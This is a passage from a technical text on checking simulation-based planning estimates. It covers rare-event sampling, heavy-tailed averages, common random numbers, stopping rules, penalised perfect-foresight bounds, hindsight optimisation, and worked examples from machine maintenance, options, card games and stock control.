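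Raising a hazard's probability at every simulated step causes the same growth unless the planner does it selectively. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of the rare event as a state value v(s). Ideally, the planner multiplies each transition probability by v(s′)/v(s), which steers every path towards the event. Each step then has weight v(s)/v(s′), and the product of these weights along a path that ends in the event is v of the starting state, which is the exact answer. Because v is unknown, practical methods learn an approximation to it.

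### When a few losses dominate the average

Rare, huge losses can make a sample average unreliable. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for x above 1. The average loss is 3, but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error doesn't estimate any finite quantity. With n draws, the typical error of the sample average shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many draws. The sample average is too low in about two-thirds of large samples, because the true average depends partly on huge losses that most samples don't contain.

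The sample average is occasionally far too high. For such distributions, a large error in the average nearly always comes from one extreme draw, a fact that Van Parys and Zwart (2025) use in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*. With n draws, the chance that the average is too high by more than Δ is about n times the chance that a single draw exceeds nΔ. For the losses above, the average of 1,000 draws is at least twice the true mean about 0.6% of the time. With 100,000 draws, this still happens about 0.06% of the time, whereas for bounded losses the chance would fall exponentially with the number of draws.

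*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys estimators that resist extreme draws. One of them, the *median of means*, splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The median of means is the wrong remedy for a missed hazard. In the fire inspection example, with 100 draws in ten blocks, it is zero more than 99% of the time, while the plain average reflects a fire in 63% of samples.

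Van Parys and Zwart point out that such estimators treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, although overestimates are worse for a decision-maker. For rewards that are never negative, they recommend using the lowest mean among all distributions within a set Kullback–Leibler distance of the data. This works because the rewards are known not to fall below zero. If losses have no known limit, no sample can bound their average, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to change the answer. The owner's bound of 30 on the cost of skipping an inspection depended on knowing that a fire costs 1,000.

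## Testing an estimate before acting on it

A planner who has estimated the value of each action can run several checks before acting on the estimates. In the simulator, the early checks test whether one action really beats another, and later ones measure how much the chosen policy earns and how much more any policy could earn.

### Comparing actions under the same luck

Suppose the owner of a worn machine compares servicing it with running it, and the careless policy of always running makes the later choices. If X is the total from one rollout that services first and Y the total from one that runs first, then

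Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Independent rollouts have zero covariance. *Common random numbers* make the covariance positive by using the same random numbers to simulate both actions. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, a tutorial by Brown and Smith (2022), describes one way to do this. The planner draws one uniform random number for each step in advance, and the simulator computes the next state from that number and the action. In the machine example, a good machine becomes worn if the number is below 0.3, and a worn machine breaks if it is below 0.2. Once the two simulated machines are in the same state, their states remain identical, and all later rewards cancel in the difference.

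The variances of X and Y are 184 and 273, so the difference between independent rollouts has variance 456. With the shared list, the covariance is 150 and the variance of the difference falls to 156. The owner then needs about 12 rollouts per action instead of 34 to choose correctly 98% of the time.

Common random numbers save more rollouts when most of the randomness is unrelated to the choice. Suppose the owner has nineteen other machines, all good now and all run until they break. With independent rollouts of the whole workshop, the difference between actions has a variance of about 9,070, and the same reliability takes about 680 rollouts per action. With common random numbers, the rewards from the other nineteen machines cancel exactly, and 12 rollouts per action are still enough. Each machine needs its own random number at each step, even if that number goes unused. Otherwise, servicing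 one machine can change which numbers the others get, and their rewards may no longer cancel.

The variance of the difference also depends on how the simulator uses the random numbers. If a worn machine breaks when its number is above 0.8, instead of below 0.2, the variance is 236 and the owner needs 18 rollouts per action. Common random numbers can even increase the variance. If one action bets on heads and the other on tails, using the same coin flip for both doubles it compared with separate flips, because one bet wins exactly when the other loses.

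The planner has to calculate the standard error from the paired differences, since the two separate standard errors leave out the covariance. Shared randomness also reduces the optimizer's curse. For two equally good and equally noisy actions, a correlation of 0.67, as in this example, reduces the average amount by which the higher estimate exceeds the true value from 0.56 standard errors to 0.32.

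### Stopping after several looks

Most people simulate a batch, look at the result and simulate more if it is unclear. But a 95% interval has a 5% error rate only if the planner looks once. If two actions are equally good and the planner checks after every batch, the chance that at least one check shows a "significant" difference is 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The chance approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit. These false differences do no harm when the actions are equal, but repeated checking can also lead a planner to stop early and choose an action that is slightly worse.

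A simple remedy is to fix the number of looks K in advance and divide the allowed error δ equally among them. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most δ. Doubling the sample between looks keeps K small. With looks after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 pairs of rollouts and δ = 5%, each look gets 1%, so the owner stops only when the difference exceeds 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96. Under a normal approximation, this rule stops by the third look at least 88% of the time for the worn machine with common random numbers. With more than two actions, the planner must also divide δ among the comparisons.

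The rule still fails if the first look misses a rare event. Take again the owner who knows the exact value of every next state and simulates only the next run. If none of the first ten machines breaks, the standard error is zero, so the owner stops and runs the machine. A safer margin uses the range of the possible differences, w, in place of their measured spread:

w √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

Here w is 27, the difference in value between a machine that survives and one that breaks. After ten draws the margin is 13.9, which is too wide for the owner to stop sampling. After 160 draws it is 3.47, almost exactly the true gap of 3.49, so the owner can decide only about half the time. A margin based on the measured spread instead of w would usually have let the owner decide sooner.

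If two actions are nearly tied, no reasonable number of samples will separate them. The planner therefore also needs a rule for stopping when the observed difference plus the margin is too small to matter. Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon rollouts had a rule of this sort for moves too close to the best one so far to be worth separating.

### What the chosen policy really earns

After choosing a policy, the planner simulates it on fresh samples and averages the total rewards. This average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected total reward, and so a lower bound on the optimal value, up to sampling noise. The stochastic mesh method uses fresh price paths in the same way.

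Haugh and Kogan (2008), in *Duality Theory and Approximate Dynamic Programming for Pricing American Options*, recommend testing the exercise rule on new paths when option prices come from regression on simulated paths. The regression price often has a large upward bias, while the rule's value on new paths is typically a much better estimate. They also give a bound on how far the rule falls short of the optimal rule, which adds up the errors in the fitted values over all exercise dates. In practice the shortfall does not grow that way, because many of those errors do not change any exercise decision.

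The planner's own estimate can be too low as well. The three-step sampled tree, with ten draws per action and zeros at the leaves, values a good machine at about 25. An owner who rebuilds the tree at every step and takes the action it rates highest earns about 77.4, since this policy runs a worn machine only about 17% of the time. The test has to simulate the re-planning too, which takes up to 8,420 simulator calls per decision. Simulating 100 futures of 55 steps therefore takes up to 46 million calls, and the standard error is still about 0.9. The reward after step 55 is positive, so leaving it out keeps the result a lower bound.

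New samples avoid the optimizer's curse only if they are not also used to choose a policy. If a planner tests twenty policies on new samples and reports the highest average, that average tends to overestimate the chosen policy's value, so the planner needs another set of samples to estimate it.

### Seeing the future, for a price

Suppose fresh samples show that the careless policy earns 63.01 from a good machine. The owner cannot tell from that number alone whether a better policy would earn 64 or 80. The owner also needs an upper bound on what any policy could earn.

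A planner can get an upper bound on the optimal value by assuming the decision maker knows the future in advance. It samples a complete future, finds the best sequence of actions for it, and averages the resulting rewards over many sampled futures. Knowing more can't reduce the best achievable reward, so this average is at least the optimal value. Each sampled future is also a problem without chance, which is often easy to solve.

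This bound can be weak. For example, a player can either guess how a hidden fair coin has landed, which pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or take a safe payment of 0.6. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, so the safe payment is better. But a planner that solves each sampled future separately guesses right every time, so it values guessing at 1. More samples do not help, because each one gives 1.

The upper bound can be corrected by subtracting a penalty for foresight. In each sampled future, the penalty for an action is its outcome minus its average outcome over what could have happened. A correct guess earns 1 and the average is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the player keeps 0.5. A wrong guess earns 0, so the penalty is −0.5, and subtracting it raises the player's result to 0.5. The safe payment involves no chance, so it has no penalty and stays at 0.6. The best net result is 0.6 in every future,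 so the upper bound is 0.6, which is the true value.

With several steps, the outcome includes the value of the state that follows. The penalty at each step is

r + γ V̂(s′) − E[ r + γ V̂(s′) ],

where V̂ is any guess at the state values and E averages over what the decision maker could not yet know. For a policy that does not look ahead, this penalty averages zero, so subtracting it leaves the policy's expected reward unchanged. A clairvoyant who faces the same penalties can copy that policy or do better. The clairvoyant's average is therefore an upper bound for every honest policy, whatever V̂ is. If V̂ is the true V*, the bound is exact and every sampled future gives the same number.

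Rogers, and separately Haugh and Kogan, developed this bound for options. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) extended it to general decision problems and to partial foresight, in a paper with the same title as the later tutorial. Their ideal penalty left out the reward r because they assumed that the decision maker knows it when acting. In the coin problem the reward is unknown when acting and no later rewards follow, so a penalty based only on V̂ would be zero and the bound would stay at 1. The tutorial's penalty includes the reward, as does the one in *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020).

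A penalty of the wrong size still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. At half strength, a correct guess scores 0.75 after the penalty, so the bound is 0.75. At double strength, a correct guess scores 0, but a deliberately wrong guess scores 1 because its penalty is negative, so the bound is back at 1.

Noise in the penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the player doesn't know that the coin is fair and, in each sampled future, estimates the chance of heads from a few extra tosses. The clairvoyant sees those tosses too and picks the guess they happen to favour. The bound averages 0.80 with two extra tosses, 0.65 with ten and 0.601 with a hundred. Brown and colleagues prove that, in general, unbiased estimates of the penalty keep the bound valid but never tighten it.

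### The machine with and without foresight

An owner who can see the future runs a worn machine until the step in which it would break, and services it then instead. Without a penalty for this foresight, the owner averages 86.25 starting from a good machine, 7.5 above the true optimum.

For the penalty, the owner can use the values of the careless policy, which are all that the rollouts provide: 63.01, 49.32 and 26.71 for a good, worn and broken machine. The penalties are then:

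| Action | What happens | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| run a good machine | stays good | 3.70 | 6.30 |
| run a good machine | wears out | −8.63 | 18.63 |
| run a worn machine | survives | 4.07 | 4.93 |
| run a worn machine | breaks | −16.27 | 25.27 |

Knowing the future no longer helps. Running a worn machine through a safe step now earns 4.93, but a good machine at the next step is always worth more than that. Running a worn machine into a breakdown earns 25.27, which is less than the repair costs one step later. The clairvoyant therefore services a worn machine in every future, as an owner without foresight could, and the bound is exactly 78.74.

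The values used in this penalty are between 14 and 22 too low, but the bound is still exact because the penalty depends only on the differences between the values of possible next states. Brown and Smith make the same point about penalties that look only a few periods ahead, which can work well even when their values are poor estimates.

The owner knows that the careless policy earns at least 80% of the best possible reward, 63.01 out of 78.74. Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018) suggest reading the bounds as a ratio in *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation*. With the unpenalised bound, the owner could claim only 73%. The clairvoyant's actions also show where the careless policy loses reward, because the two differ only when the machine is worn. Servicing the machine in that state closes the gap completely.

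Bounds can also settle a single choice. Servicing a worn machine and then following the improved policy earns 70.87, which is a lower bound on the value of servicing. The penalised upper bound on running the machine first, with the best possible play afterwards, is 67.38. This is below 70.87, which rules out running. Without a penalty, the upper bound for running is 76.01, which is too high to rule it out.

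### Choosing by hindsight

Some planners use the clairvoyant's values to choose actions rather than to bound a policy. *Hindsight optimisation* samples futures, finds the best total reward in each future after each possible first action, and takes the first action with the highest average. For the worn machine, it values running at 76.01 and servicing at 77.63. It correctly chooses servicing, but the gap of 1.62 is less than half the true gap of 3.49.

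If a worn machine broke with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, hindsight optimisation would value running it at 82.12 and servicing it at 79.96, and so would run it. Servicing is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.071, but hindsight optimisation services the machine only above about 0.156. It overvalues worn machines because it assumes that the owner will always service them just in time. At a probability of 0.1, this mistake reduces the long-run reward from a worn machine from 70.87 to 64.86.

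Card programs use a similar method called *perfect information Monte Carlo*. They deal the hidden cards at random many times, solve each deal as if all hands were visible, and play the card with the best average result. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook calls this "averaging over clairvoyancy" and gives an example in which the advice is absurd. Yet by 2001 GIB, which was built mainly on this method, was said to be the strongest bridge program in the world and about as good as human experts.

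Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) set out to explain this in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*. They start from an error that Ian Frank and David Basin had named *strategy fusion*, in which the program plans a different move for each deal although the player cannot tell the deals apart. This error causes a wrong move only if one part of the game contains moves that win in some deals and lose in others, and another part contains a move that is reliably better. The coin problem meets both conditions. If the safe option gave a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the planner would still value guessing at 1, but guessing would be the right choice.

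Long and colleagues then asked how often real games meet such conditions. They generated artificial two-player games with eight moves, two options per move and eight possible hands per player, and compared the method with an equilibrium player that they computed by a separate algorithm. They varied three properties:

- *Leaf correlation* is the chance that the last move makes no difference to the result.
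- *Bias* is how strongly the remaining positions favour one side.
- The *disambiguation factor* is how quickly play reveals the hidden information.

In tests of 10,000 games per setting, the method did worst when leaf correlation was low. Low correlation leaves important choices open until the end, and the program assumes it will make them correctly, so its early moves seem not to matter. Bias had a small effect. Faster disclosure increased the method's advantage over random play, and near full disclosure the method played almost as well as the equilibrium player.

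In the card games skat and hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was about 0.6. In artificial games with those properties, the method lost about 0.1 points per game against the equilibrium player, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gained about 0.4 over random play. Its losses in real skat were also small. About 15% of skat games are undecided with three tricks left, and in those games the method's mistakes lose 0.42 tournament points per deal. Over a 180-deal tournament, that adds up to about 11 points, compared with a standard deviation of 778.

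Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and keeps the players' cards hidden until the end. Playing second against an opponent who knew how it played, the method lost 0.166 bets per game, while correct play would have won 0.056. Long and colleagues did not test such opponents in the artificial games, so the figures for skat and hearts may be too favourable. The real games also lie at the two extremes of the scale, which leaves the middle untested.

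A planner with a simulator can also ask whether the true state becomes clear before the important choices. If it does, planning by hindsight does little harm. The worn machine gives no warning before it breaks, so an owner who plans by hindsight relies on information they won't have when they decide. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, likewise note that perfect-information bounds are limited in the many problems where knowing the future is quite valuable.

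### Bounds for options and stock control

For an American option, the clairvoyant exercises on the best date of each path. On the eight paths in Longstaff and Schwartz's example, this would earn 0.124 on average, compared with 0.114 under their exercise rule, though eight paths are far too few to price an option. The penalty is a *martingale*, the running total of winnings from fair bets, which the planner subtracts from the payoff at each date before taking the maximum. Rogers (2002) tried this on four examples in *Monte Carlo valuation of American options* and called the accuracy "surprising" even for very simple martingales.

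In 2004, Leif Andersen and Mark Broadie built the martingale from an exercise rule instead of a fitted value function. At each date on each path, they estimate the value of following the rule with a separate batch of simulations, each of which runs until the rule exercises the option or the option expires. The penalty for the machine, based on the careless policy, uses the same idea with exact values. The nested simulations take a lot of computation, and Brown and colleagues point out that the work can grow with the square of the number of dates. With 100 paths, 50 dates and 1,000 inner simulations of 25 dates each, it comes to 125 million simulated steps. The method gives an upper bound on the option's value from any exercise rule, and the difference between that bound and the rule's own value limits how much a better rule could add.

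Stock control offers a cleaner test because small versions can be solved exactly. In the tutorial's examples, a shop orders goods over five periods to minimise its total cost, so the clairvoyant's cost is now a lower bound. The penalty, calculated only one period ahead, replaces the actual cost of leftover stock or unmet demand with the expected cost, as in the coin problem.

| Demand | Lowest possible cost | Bound with penalty | Bound without penalty |
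| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steady scatter, changing demand | 293.94 | 292.58 | 248.00 |
| steady scatter, changing prices | 752.45 | 752.42 | 705.00 |
| wide scatter, changing demand | 607.14 | 599.85 | 248.00 |
| wide scatter, changing prices | 1,092.10 | 1,068.53 | 705.00 |

At a mean demand of 30, the standard deviation is 5.5 in the "steady" case and 30.5 in the "wide" one. The clairvoyant shop orders what it will sell, so without a penalty its cost depends only on average demand, and the bound is as low as 41% of the true minimum. With the penalty, the bound is within about 2% of the true minimum in all four cases.

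Brown, Smith and Sun applied the method to a harder version with ten periods, changing prices and a demand pattern that the shop never observes directly. An exact solution would take about 10^12 optimisations. In 84 cases, they tested ordering rules that look zero, one or two periods ahead, with 1,000 simulated histories each. Computing the bounds took little extra time. For the two-period rule, it added 1.2 seconds to a simulation that took 663 seconds. In most cases the gap was narrow enough to stop with the simplest rule.

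The clairvoyant doesn't have to see the whole future. When Brown and colleagues revealed future demand but kept prices uncertain, the zero-period bounds were about the same, but their average standard error fell from $0.82 to $0.22. The problem to solve for each history was slightly larger, but it averaged over prices exactly instead of sampling them.

### What a wide gap leaves open

A wide gap between a policy's cost and the lower bound can mean a poor policy, a weak penalty or both. In one of the 84 cases, where demand could drop and never recover, the simplest ordering rule cost $111 and the lower bound was $92. Brown and colleagues compared the clairvoyant's orders with the rule's and saw that the clairvoyant cut its orders just before demand fell. The rule ordered too much because it was based on the assumption that leftover stock would always replace a future purchase. The penalty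 was based on the same assumption, so it charged the clairvoyant too little.

They replaced that assumption with a value that included the cost of holding unsold stock. The rule's cost fell to $107.5 and the bound rose to $107.0. The gap narrowed by $18.5, with $3.5 coming from a better rule and $15 from a better bound, so most of the original gap was not evidence of a poor rule. The remaining $0.5 is no larger than typical sampling error for bounds of this kind.

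The new rule did worse than the old one in some other cases, but in every case one of the two came within 2% of the lowest possible cost. A planner may have to try several penalties and policies before the gap closes, and if it stays wide after that, the planner still can't tell whether the policy is good or bad.

The same bounds can also help during planning. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) calculates penalised bounds for the smaller problems that a tree search reaches.

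### Checking against real records

None of these checks can detect an error in the simulator, so the owner also needs records of real machines. Suppose the simulator gives a worn machine a 0.05 probability of breaking when run, but the log shows that 8 of 40 broke. If the simulator were right, the probability of 8 or more breakdowns would be about 0.0007. The owner should also compare the records with the simulator separately for each state and action, because an error in a state that the policy rarely visits barely changes the average reward.

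| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the best action changes with each new set of draws | noise as large as the gap between actions | common random numbers, then more draws |
| the standard error is zero or very small after few draws | the sample missed a rare event | a margin based on the range, or sampling the event more often |
| fresh samples earn less than the planner estimated | the same draws chose the policy and valued it | use the fresh value |
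| fresh samples earn more than the planner estimated | a short horizon, low leaf values or a weak base policy | nothing, unless the ranking of actions is also in doubt |
| the best action changes as the horizon grows | late consequences or errors in the leaf values | a longer horizon or better leaf values |
| hindsight favours an action that does badly in fresh simulation | the action pays only for someone who knows the future | a penalty for foresight |
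| the lower and upper bounds are far apart | a poor policy, a weak penalty or both | compare the clairvoyant's actions with the policy's |
| the upper bound is below the lower bound by more than the noise | a programming error, often a penalty that does not average zero | test the penalty on an ordinary policy |
| every check passes but real results differ | a wrong simulator | compare it with records, state by state |
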